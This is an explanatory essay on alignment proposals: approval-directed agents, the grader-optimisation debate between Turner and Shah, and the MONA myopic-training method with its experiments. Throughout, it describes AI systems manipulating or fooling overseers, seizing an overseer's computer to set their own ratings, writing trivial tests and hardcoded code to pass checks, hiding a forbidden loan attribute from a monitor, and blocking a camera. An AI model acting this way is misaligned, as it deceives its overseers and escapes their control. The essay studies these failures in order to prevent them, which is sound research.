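Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and the system has to choose a box. Hugh would have to find out where the diamond is to rate the outcome, but he can rate the choice just by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given the system's evidence. If he has that evidence and thinks for at least as long as the system can, his rating will guide the system as well as a rating based on the diamond's actual location would.

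The argument depends on Hugh having all the system's evidence. If Arthur has readings from the deep water and Hugh doesn't, Hugh may approve of the settling agent for the same reason the residents liked the video. Christiano regards it as a key open question whether AI assistants can help people understand everything the system understands. Alignment researchers call this problem informed oversight.

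Rating actions still requires forecasts. To rate the settling agent, Hugh has to predict what it will do, and his prediction can be wrong. But he avoids searching through detailed forecasts for the one that looks best, provided he doesn't ask a world model to forecast each action for him.

Approving actions also gives the agent fewer options to search. Suppose the clean-up takes 20 decisions with ten options each. There are 10²⁰ complete plans, but an agent that chooses one step at a time compares only 200 actions. If one in 1,000 plans and one in 1,000 actions are deceptive, a search over all the plans is practically certain to find deceptive ones, while the step-by-step agent has only an 18% chance of encountering any.

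The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the step-by-step agent, because steps that look harmless can add up to a harmful plan. Hugh might approve a small dose of settling agent every Monday and never consider what a year of doses would do. He therefore has to think about where each step leads, which involves some of the same difficulty as judging a predicted future.

### An approval-maximiser looks for mistakes

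Approving actions does not remove the Goodhart problem, as Christiano concedes in another essay, *In defense of maximization*. The essay describes a system whose overseer reviews a small share of the proposed actions before they happen. The system always proposes the action that the overseer would approve of most if they reviewed it.

The top-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands and expects to have impossibly good consequences. It might come with an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the proposal could let the system take over the overseer's computer and set its own rating. An approval-maximiser searches for such actions, and Christiano writes that, whatever the odds of finding one, it "would be unfortunate to build a system that actively seeks them out".

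He has four reasons for being less worried than this might suggest. The first is that the overseer rates actions, not consequences, so the main dangers are deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer, whereas an outcome-maximiser could also find strange futures that satisfy the letter of its goal. This narrows the problem, but the remaining dangers are still significant, given how persuasive AI systems were in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Abstract approval-direction* adds that the incentive to manipulate applies only when a person sees the action, not when the system carries it out. It also acknowledges that some safety researchers consider even this limited incentive a deal-breaker.

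The overseer can also get help from other AI systems about as capable as the agent, which could point out misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections, or argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a helper is more likely to be exploited if its output directly trains the agent, or if the agent understands its own situation. A helper that checks for something largely unrelated to the agent's objective is less likely to be exploited. A helper that corrects the overseer's ratings is similar to one that trains the agent directly, because the agent gains by fooling it.

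His third suggestion is to have slightly weaker AI systems test the rating process in advance. This would be valuable against a proposal that takes over the overseer's computer as soon as it appears on the screen, since nobody could repair the damage afterwards. But weaker systems may miss an attack that the agent would find. Testing therefore works best if each new agent is only a little more capable than the last, which developers don't always control.

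The last and most ambitious response is to make Arthur approval-directed on the inside as well, so that he performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, not because it helps find a highly rated action. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for ways to mislead him, so Arthur wouldn't do one even if it led to higher ratings. The smallest steps in Arthur's thinking can't work like this, because working out what Hugh would approve of takes many small steps of its own. Christiano expects these smallest steps to be simple routines, too weak to outwit anyone.

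One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level, since he can misjudge an internal step just as he can misjudge an action. That seems right, although a single harmless-looking calculation gives Arthur less room to trick him than a long proposal does. A bigger obstacle is that the internal steps of a neural network aren't in a form Hugh could rate. Christiano calls internal approval the biggest open question about the design. He has also suggested that approval-directed behaviour built from approved small steps may be more brittle than goal-directed behaviour built from small goals.

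He concludes in the essay that these safeguards are plausibly sufficient, and he knows of no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval goes especially wrong. He would still feel more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

### Proposals that win Hugh over when he reads them

A reader of the 2014 essay offered a scenario, though not a realistic one, in which a computer with unlimited processing power has a scan of Hugh that is accurate to the atom. For every possible course of action, the computer wakes a copy of Hugh, gives him a detailed description and has him set a dial. At least one of those descriptions will brainwash Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

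One reply was that the computer finds such a sequence only if it searches over sequences. If Hugh rates one action at a time, the computer can find only single actions whose descriptions sway him. Another point in the reply was that a sequence that affects Hugh when he reads about it isn't necessarily harmful when someone carries it out.

The second point is true but only mildly comforting. If a description manipulates Hugh into approving, his rating no longer depends on what the actions do. They might be pointless, or they might drain the lake into the town. The first point is stronger, as long as an action is something like "turn the valve to the left". It offers little protection if an action can be a ten-page proposal, which has plenty of room for manipulative text.

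The same reply recommended making Hugh smarter than whatever generates the actions, but conceded that even a stupid generator will eventually produce something Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

### Turner's objection: evaluation-child and value-child

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against all designs in which one part, the actor, proposes plans in order to get high scores from another part, the grader. Turner calls this grader-optimisation. The grader could be a hypothetical question, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, and needn't be a device that the agent could tamper with. Approval-directed agents are one of the main designs Turner criticises.

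Turner uses a story to explain the problem. A mother whose child keeps getting into trouble at school can shape what he cares about in one of two ways. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well, while evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first, both children do their homework. As evaluation-child gets a little smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. When he is much smarter, he studies his model of his mother as a programmer studies code. He may find that writing strange symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has only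 ever cared about high evaluations, so he has no reason not to do it.

Value-child can make mistakes too. He might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain so that he can concentrate better. But he would rather avoid plans that fool him, because they lead to less hard work, while evaluation-child uses all of his intelligence to look for them.

If Arthur's motive is the rating, extra intelligence helps him find plans that fool Hugh. This contradicts Christiano's claim that a surprisingly smart Arthur would only waste some of his intelligence. One part of the system then works to trick the grader while another works to avoid being tricked. Turner compares this to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast, an image from earlier writing on AI safety.

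Turner also denies that the problem comes from the complexity of human values, because a superintelligent agent that could search over every plan it might carry out in the real world would fool a grader of flower-planting or tic-tac-toe as well. Turner does not think that valuing evaluations of diamonds is a slightly inaccurate version of valuing diamonds, either. Two fanatics, one for pink diamonds and one for white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that cares about evaluations of diamonds would probably make none.

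Judging a plan is often easier than coming up with one, but Turner argues that this no longer holds when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to exploit it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

Turner concedes that approval-directed agents search over actions instead of whole plans, and that there are exponentially fewer actions. If an agent has only a few actions to choose from, Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, a smart agent will find some that seriously mislead the overseer. Even with ten plausible choices for each of 300 words, there would be 10³⁰⁰ possible texts.

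Christiano relied on small actions to prevent attacks, and Turner agrees that small actions help. But people now want AI agents to write programs, reports and engineering proposals, which are large actions. Splitting a proposal into single words would make each choice small, but Hugh couldn't sensibly rate a word without knowing what the rest of the proposal would say.

### Motivated by ratings or trained with ratings

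Turner's argument is about what an agent is trying to do, so it doesn't apply to every agent that learned from ratings. For example, people can train a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. The finished robot may contain a procedure for doing backflips and no representation of the people who judged it, in which case it isn't pursuing their ratings even though it learned from them.

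Christiano's original Arthur predicts Hugh's rating every time he acts. If designers use Hugh's ratings only to train a network, the result may be an agent like Arthur, an agent that wants a healthy lake, or something else. Turner expects training methods based on human judgement, such as debate between AI systems, to produce mostly agents with their own goals rather than grader-optimisers.

Goodhart effects can occur even when no part of the system is trying to get high ratings, as with best-of-n selection. Training can also cause them. For example, the models in the study by Wen and colleagues may simply have learned a persuasive style. Changing the agent's motive would stop it from deliberately searching for mistakes, but the mistakes introduced during training would remain.

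### Shah's reply: instilled values can be wrong too

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a search for highly rated plans favours errors in the rating, but asked why value-child would do any better. Value-child's story starts after his mother has given him the right values. She might instead have produced an almost-value-child, who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

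People who train an AI system can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose they want it to make diamonds, and it holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If the trainers are fooled and reward it, it may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz. In both cases the trainers would have misjudged a plan, as with a grader-optimiser, but the mistake would now be part of the agent's goals.

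Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner's follow-up essay, describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person with a taste for candy will get candy in many ways without having a flawless definition of it. The taste directs the person's planning, and the person doesn't plan ways to exploit gaps in it. Shah accepted that an agent can do well with imperfect values, but not that this settles the matter, because an agent that values quartz directs its planning just as forcefully towards quartz.

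How accurate an agent's values must be also depends on what the agent is for. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that small flaws in values are dangerous in an agent that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. He thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which would tolerate much more error. An agent managing a lake can have a somewhat mistaken idea of a healthy lake without ruining it, if it stops when the town tells it to.

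Shah also argues that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. If the grader is given only a finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the agent can easily hide what the plan is for. But designers could also give the grader the reasoning that led to the plan, or even the agent's whole training history. A good grader would reject a plan to look for its own weaknesses, or one that makes the agent much smarter without also improving the grader.

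Shah also thinks that much of the danger comes from how the system generates plans. Whether the score measures diamonds or approval, a search through everything that could raise it will find more misleading plans than a planner that suggests variations on familiar ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the result depended on the number of candidates and the share of deceptive ones, not on anyone's motives.

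Whether a grader can be good enough depends on the grader and the agent. Shah didn't show that any existing grader would be good enough, and Turner didn't show that all of them must fail. The 90% and 95% figures are judgements about a contest that nobody had run between systems of that ability.

### Approval from an imagined overseer

Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He doesn't expect Christiano's methods for building such agents to work, but thinks the basic idea may have some merit.

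Byrnes starts from a comparison Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a scoring program may rewrite the program. Designers can prevent this by having the current program score each plan, since the plan to rewrite it will usually score badly. Similarly, an agent that tries to maximise a person's future approval may brainwash the person. If the agent instead rates each plan by what the person would think of it now, the plan to brainwash them gets a low rating.

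According to Byrnes, people already do something like this when they take pride in a virtue. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it and drops the idea.

Approving actions instead of outcomes would stop many plans to manipulate the real Hugh, but it would not obviously stop evaluation-child, who has found a plan that fools the model of his mother in his head. Byrnes names this as one of two unsolved problems. The real Hugh can't inspect millions of plans, so the agent needs a learned substitute, which may differ from him in ways that matter. A commenter added that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, nothing corrects it.

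The other problem is that the overseer's understanding still limits what the agent can do. If an agent is inventing new technology, the imagined Hugh won't understand most of its ideas and can't judge which ones are worth trying. Byrnes offers no solution to either problem. He is studying human pride to learn how such a motive works, not as a design to copy.

### Where Turner and Shah still disagree

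Both accept that searching for a high evaluation finds errors in it, and both expect that training with human judgement will often produce agents with goals of their own. They differ over which kind of agent would be easier to make safe. Turner summarised the disagreement roughly as follows, including a guess at Shah's view:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, according to Turner |
|---|---|---|
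| Get an agent to care about a grader's evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make those evaluations lead to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get an agent to care about a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Make that value lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

Turner never found a precise definition of a grader-optimiser. Turner's example of an agent that isn't one was a short program that keeps changing a plan as long as the predicted number of diamonds goes up. To Shah, this looked just like an agent optimising the output of a grader. Turner answered that the agents differ in what they learned to think of. An agent rewarded for diamonds in training will come up with plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high evaluations will come up with plans such as studying the evaluator. Shah replied that the argument then depends on the training history, and that Turner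 hadn't explained how to get a good one.

A third researcher defended Turner's side by arguing that designers have one more problem to solve with a grader-optimiser than with an agent that has values. They have to give either agent the right motive, but for a grader-optimiser they also have to build a grader that it can't fool. Shah thought that the two problems have a common cause, which is that people find it hard to judge an AI system's plans accurately. If designers can't judge plans accurately, they will reward the wrong ones in training and instil the wrong values, but if they can, they already have a good grader.

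Shah admitted that this argument is loose. Judgement that is right 80% of the time might be enough to instil decent values, while a grader that an agent is trying to fool might have to be right more than 99% of the time. If so, Turner is right about what matters in practice. Shah challenged others to describe a method that instils the right values without accurate judgement of plans, or a failure that could happen only to a grader-optimiser.

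The third researcher and Shah came to agree that the most promising approach is to examine why an agent chose a plan as well as predict where it leads. Shah still leaned towards grader-optimisers if forced to choose, because people don't fully know what they want and an agent that defers to a grader can let them work it out as they go. Turner has since described the original argument as a medium-sized insight that might one day apply to agents built from language models.

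Experiments could settle some of this, but a single test may not be enough. Suppose designers train three agents on lakes where clear water was always safe, and the agents end up with different motives. The agents are then tested twice on a lake with toxic mud, which they can detect. In the first test they know that the residents can't detect the mud, and in the second they know that the residents can.

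| What the agent cares about | Residents can't detect the toxins | Residents can detect the toxins |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Settling agent | Dredging |
| Clear water | Settling agent | Settling agent |
| A healthy lake | Dredging | Dredging |

The first test can't distinguish Turner's problem from Shah's, because the agent that aims for high ratings and the one that aims for clear water make the same choice. The second test separates them, unless an agent detects the test and behaves differently. Designers could repeat both tests with training ratings of varying accuracy to see how accurate the ratings must be before training produces agents that aim for a healthy lake. They could then compare that with the accuracy needed to keep an agent that aims for high ratings from fooling the residents.

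## Training on immediate approval from a far-sighted overseer

Suppose the residents rate each step of the clean-up separately, and the system learns from their ratings by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, so the system can still learn to take early steps that make high ratings easier to get later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that removes this payoff. The method credits an action only with its immediate reward, but an overseer looks ahead and adds to that reward according to how useful the action seems for the future. The idea goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

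MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high total reward that no single step would earn alone. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward is exactly right, so a strange move that wins is a good move. If the reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or could be exploiting the error. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn such strategies, whether they are good or bad.

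### The two objectives side by side

At step i, the agent is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. The training methods differ in what each action should maximise:

| Training method | Quantity to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
| Myopic optimisation without approval | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

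Here r is the reward, E stands for the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA splits the reward into an immediate part, rᴵ, and the approval, rᴬ, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Its objective has no terms for later steps. Designers can cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train as usual.

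For example, suppose the system first decides where to put the lake's monitoring stations and then chooses a treatment. The residents rate the placement, and the treatment earns a reward based on the stations' readings. The numbers are invented:

| Placement | Approval of the placement | Reward if the system then uses the settling agent | Reward if it then dredges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 6 | 9 | 7 |
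| Some stations in deep water | 7 | 2 | 7 |

With γ at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours surface stations followed by the settling agent, for a total of 15. Under MONA, the placement earns only its own approval, so the system puts some stations in deep water. It then dredges, because the settling agent would now get bad readings. The lake ends up clean, and the total is 14, the highest possible with deep stations.

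A MONA agent can still behave as if it plans ahead, just as language models trained to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs. But under MONA, an action gets credit for its future usefulness only if the overseer can foresee that usefulness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns by trial and error which early actions lead to reward later, whether or not anyone understands why.

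### What the agent still has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action can affect the variable and the variable affects something that the training objective counts. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, there must be a path from the action through the variable to a reward that counts.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state and, through it, all later states. Every step's reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. In MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but nothing that comes later.

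The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, because it can gain by making the overseer believe, within a single step, that an action will turn out well. If the town asks for a complete clean-up plan and rates it, the whole plan is one step, so MONA does not protect against the settling agent.

The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model may pick up unintended goals and pursue them over many steps. Even without such goals, each step of a hack may happen to look best to the overseer. If the residents had rated surface stations 8 because they are cheaper, the MONA agent would have installed them. It would then have chosen the settling agent for its high readings, without having planned to.

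Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, give three reasons why they think it is progress to be left with only single-step hacks. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation than a long series does. A long plan can also lead to situations unlike any people have seen, where their judgement is less reliable. Designers can also choose steps small enough that no single one does much damage.

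How much this helps depends on the size of the steps. The paper recommends making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, nobody knows how small that is. Even a short program can contain a hack. In one of the experiments, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not discourage it.

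### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each comparison, both methods got the same feedback and differed only in whether training credited an early action with later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests, so an agent maximizing the total had a strong incentive to write easy tests. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

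With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's tests became narrower before its scores showed clear signs of hacking. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, its tests contained only single words or nothing, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent scored high on its own tests but badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA agent had lower measured rewards but wrote better programs. Each method was run ten times with different random seeds.

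In the second environment, the same language model summarised a loan application, then used only that summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The designers had forbidden the model to use one attribute of the applicant, and a monitor penalised any mention of that attribute in the summary. In the synthetic data, the attribute predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied only on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

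The ordinarily trained agent did much better than that because it kept using the forbidden attribute and the monitor didn't detect this. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only that attribute in the applications, the agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the change. The monitor hardly ever penalised either agent, so the MONA agent can't have learned much from its approval. The benefit came from no longer letting the reward for the decision influence how the agent wrote the summary.

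The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes for 2 points. The second point is more than the agent could lose in 50 moves, so blocking the camera is always worthwhile for an agent that looks far enough ahead.

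Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's approval in this game using a program that played it in the intended way. The approval for each position was how well that program would do from there on. The MONA agent learned to push in a single box, while agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera.

MONA can work even when the agent has already found the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. It unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. They also report that agents trained with either method tried multi-step hacks in the programming task, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

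These experiments convincingly show that crediting early actions with later rewards caused the hacking. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments so that multi-step hacking would appear and be easy to see. The two language-model environments had only two steps and used a model from 2024. In another environment, a series of auctions, the researchers expected agents to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the test was inconclusive.

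### How accurate the approval has to be

In two of the experiments, the approval poorly predicted what would work. The test checker did not account for coverage, and the loan monitor checked only one thing. MONA still produced useful agents, because they learned to program or to judge applications from the reward at the second step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this more systematically in the camera game by adding random noise to the approval and varying the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards training takes into account. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon as long as the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. A horizon of 1 was enough to learn the task when approval was accurate, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do well as approval became noisier, and longer horizons made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, the agent usually did the task without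 hacking when the horizon was set to an intermediate length.

The agent was better at avoiding the hack with no approval than with approval whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for pushing in a box. Without approval, though, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

The agent could safely look further ahead when the hack was harder, as in a version of the game where it needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess and leave a margin. A slightly longer horizon can also lower the reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead, because the medium-term prospects are misleading.

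### Hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's consequences could be tempted to carry it out and observe the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a separate model, kept fixed during training, made the decision, and they used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary.

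The agent can't arrange anything with its later self, which makes this seem safe, but it can still influence the unchanging model. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led this model to use the forbidden attribute, even though training was still myopic.

The same thing could happen with the monitoring stations. Suppose the residents let another AI system finish the clean-up in a simulation and use the resulting readings as their approval score, instead of judging the placement themselves. If that system tends to choose the settling agent, surface stations get a 9 and deep ones a 2. The system that places the stations then learns to put them at the surface, even though nobody rewards it for later steps.

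Myopic training alone doesn't prevent multi-step hacking. The overseer also has to judge each action by whether it seems like a good idea, without checking how it turned out. This reverses the usual advice to judge by results, and it conflicts with methods that show raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways an overseer could arrive at an approval rating, roughly from safest to least safe:

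| What the overseer does | What this gives up |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them | Plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Plans whose usefulness the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Assurance that the overseer knows why an action is expected to score well |
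| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | Protection from hacks that the overseer might complete without realising it |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator, and judges the result | Most of the protection, except from hacks that need something the simulator lacks |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and passes the final reward back to each step | All of the protection, since this is ordinary reinforcement learning |

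Asking overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves is very restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect it will often be better for the overseer to assume the agent will carry on, and their main experiments used this kind of approval.

With a better predictor, the residents can approve more ambitious plans, but the predictor may forecast a high score without regard to how the plan achieves it. Traders in a prediction market would correctly bet that surface stations will produce excellent readings. If the residents use the market price as their approval, they reward the hack without knowing about it. A research team that explains its forecast seems safer than a market in this respect, provided the residents can follow the explanation.

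Letting the agent finish the task in a simulator is close to having the residents rate a world model's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues think a perfect simulator would create incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator removes the incentive to exploit anything it leaves out, but it also adds errors that the agent can exploit, as the Doom agent did.

The order of the list is based mostly on argument. The loan experiment tested a version in which a fixed model replaces the overseer who finishes the task, but nobody has compared all six in a realistic setting.

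For weaker agents, the rule against looking at outcomes can be a little looser. In a reply to a reader of the blog post, Shah suggested letting the overseer see what happens immediately after an action. For example, if an agent that books restaurants clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer would see the wrong page open. This seems safe and would avoid many silly mistakes. Even without this change, the overseer sees the earlier steps, so they would probably approve of going back and not of repeating the wrong click.

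### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The approval in the camera game came from a program that already played perfectly, and no real overseer is that good. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing that program with an overseer that learns from examples.

Heath first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their own training runs, but did not repeat the full runs. The data confirm the original contrast. The ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

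To build the learned overseer, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended play, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath tried several versions, which varied the amount of data, the horizon and the way the probabilities were adjusted.

| Training | Games with hacking | Games with intended behaviour |
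|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

None of the learned overseers led to strong reward hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task. Even the best agent did what the designers wanted in only about one game in eight. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and no run with a learned overseer lasted more than 3,072. Most configurations were also run only once, so chance may have affected the results considerably.

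These results therefore don't establish that learned approval is safe or that it makes agents incompetent. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to block a camera with one. Heath acknowledges that longer training could make the agent competent or could bring the hacking back. The classifiers are also a kind of reward model, so an agent that trains against them for longer may find their errors, as in the earlier best-of-n experiments.

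### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes learning much harder without clearly making it safer. This led to a long discussion with others, including Shah, who later co-authored the MONA paper.

Ngo objects that, in practice, the overseer has to do most of the agent's thinking. To train AlphaGo, the designers only had to recognise a win, and the program learned which moves led to one. A myopic version would have needed an overseer who understood the value of each move, which could have delayed the program by years or decades. The same problem arises in everyday tasks such as sending an email. Ordinary training can delay the reward until the reply arrives, while a myopic overseer has to judge the email immediately.

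Shah agreed that this is a significant handicap, but replied that someone has to predict the consequences of actions, even when those consequences take a century to unfold. By default this would be the agent, and nobody knows how to ensure that it selects actions by what people consider good. Shah would rather leave the prediction to the overseer, assisted by AI systems that make it more capable than the agent. An agent trained this way could still surprise people, as long as the assisted overseer can see why the agent's ideas are good.

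Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. If the overseer approves of actions because they lead to good results in ten years, an agent that plans ten years ahead will be good at predicting what the overseer approves of. Ngo supports this with a piece of mathematics. Let M(s, a) be the approval of action a in state s. Then ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

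R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state, s′)

has the same best policy as myopic training on M.

In the monitoring station example with γ at 1, the reward for surface stations becomes 6 − 9 = −3, because the best rating at the next step is 9. The reward for deep stations becomes 7 − 7 = 0. Rewards at the last step stay the same. Surface stations and the settling agent then total −3 + 9 = 6, while deep stations and dredging total 0 + 7 = 7. An agent trained in the ordinary way on the converted rewards therefore also chooses the deep stations. The conversion subtracts the best rating an action makes possible at the next step, so the agent no longer gains by preparing for a high rating.

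This doesn't contradict the MONA experiments, which used the same rewards for both methods without converting them. Shah accepted the mathematics but saw no reason to convert approval into rewards, because the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserve the credit.

Shah instead thinks the main advantage is that a small error in approval probably won't make a catastrophic strategy optimal, whereas a small error in a reward can. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each action would have rejected the circling. Another participant pointed out that if a step's only purpose is to help fool the judge later, it would earn no approval when the agent takes it. Ngo answered that a person who watches closely enough to disapprove of bad behaviour could equally well penalise it under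 ordinary training.

That answer works only for behaviour that the overseer notices. In the programming task, MONA avoided the problem without anyone having to recognise that the tests were too easy. This is the best evidence that myopic training can be safer with the same supervision, and Ngo had no such experiment to consider.

### Can an overseer predict a plan without falling for it?

Ngo's most interesting objection is that predicting an agent's later actions can itself manipulate the overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by how much it contributes to a bestseller. The agent has planned a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, including the propaganda. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda influences the overseer, who then rates the first paragraph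 more highly.

The overseer could try to predict only that there will be propaganda, without imagining the text. Ngo doubts that this would be enough, because the propaganda may help the novel sell. Similarly, to approve of making a certain bolt for a rocket, an overseer has to foresee in detail what the bolt will do in the rocket. More generally, Ngo thinks that predictions with the detail needed to train a capable agent will usually be detailed enough to reproduce a manipulative plan.

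This would return the town to its original problem, since a resident who imagines the finished lake in detail could be as impressed by the clear water as one who watches a video of it. But the argument assumes that approval has to come from detailed predictions. Shah thinks people often judge actions by habits and rules they have learned over time instead. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, probably without predicting and comparing the results. Ngo granted that the main disagreement was whether an overseer can train a capable agent with judgements like these.

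An overseer can also insist on understanding each step. The residents could refuse to approve surface-only stations unless someone explains how the town will find out about the deep water. They could do this without predicting the settling agent. The rule might also block some good plans, but it seems easier to apply than forecasting in detail everything the system will do next.

Shah had also suggested that an overseer could rate individual actions after watching the whole run, which would make the overseer's job easier. Ngo pointed out that this makes manipulation possible again. If ten actions together persuade the overseer that the final state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all ten. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval supports Ngo's point, and MONA's rule against looking at outcomes excludes such ratings.

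Ngo considered an agent unlikely to start tampering directly with its reward by accident. An agent that did so would already intend to, and training would have to prevent that intention from arising. In the blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept a version of this concern and cite Ngo's essay as a main source of it. An agent with goals of its own may choose a single action that commits its future self to them, even though MONA doesn't reward this.

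### The cost in performance

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize total reward and MONA does not, so MONA agents will usually score lower. The lower score matters more when the score is a reliable measure of success. In the programming task, MONA scored lower but produced better programs. In Go, where the score is exactly right, MONA would probably just have prevented AlphaGo's Move 37.

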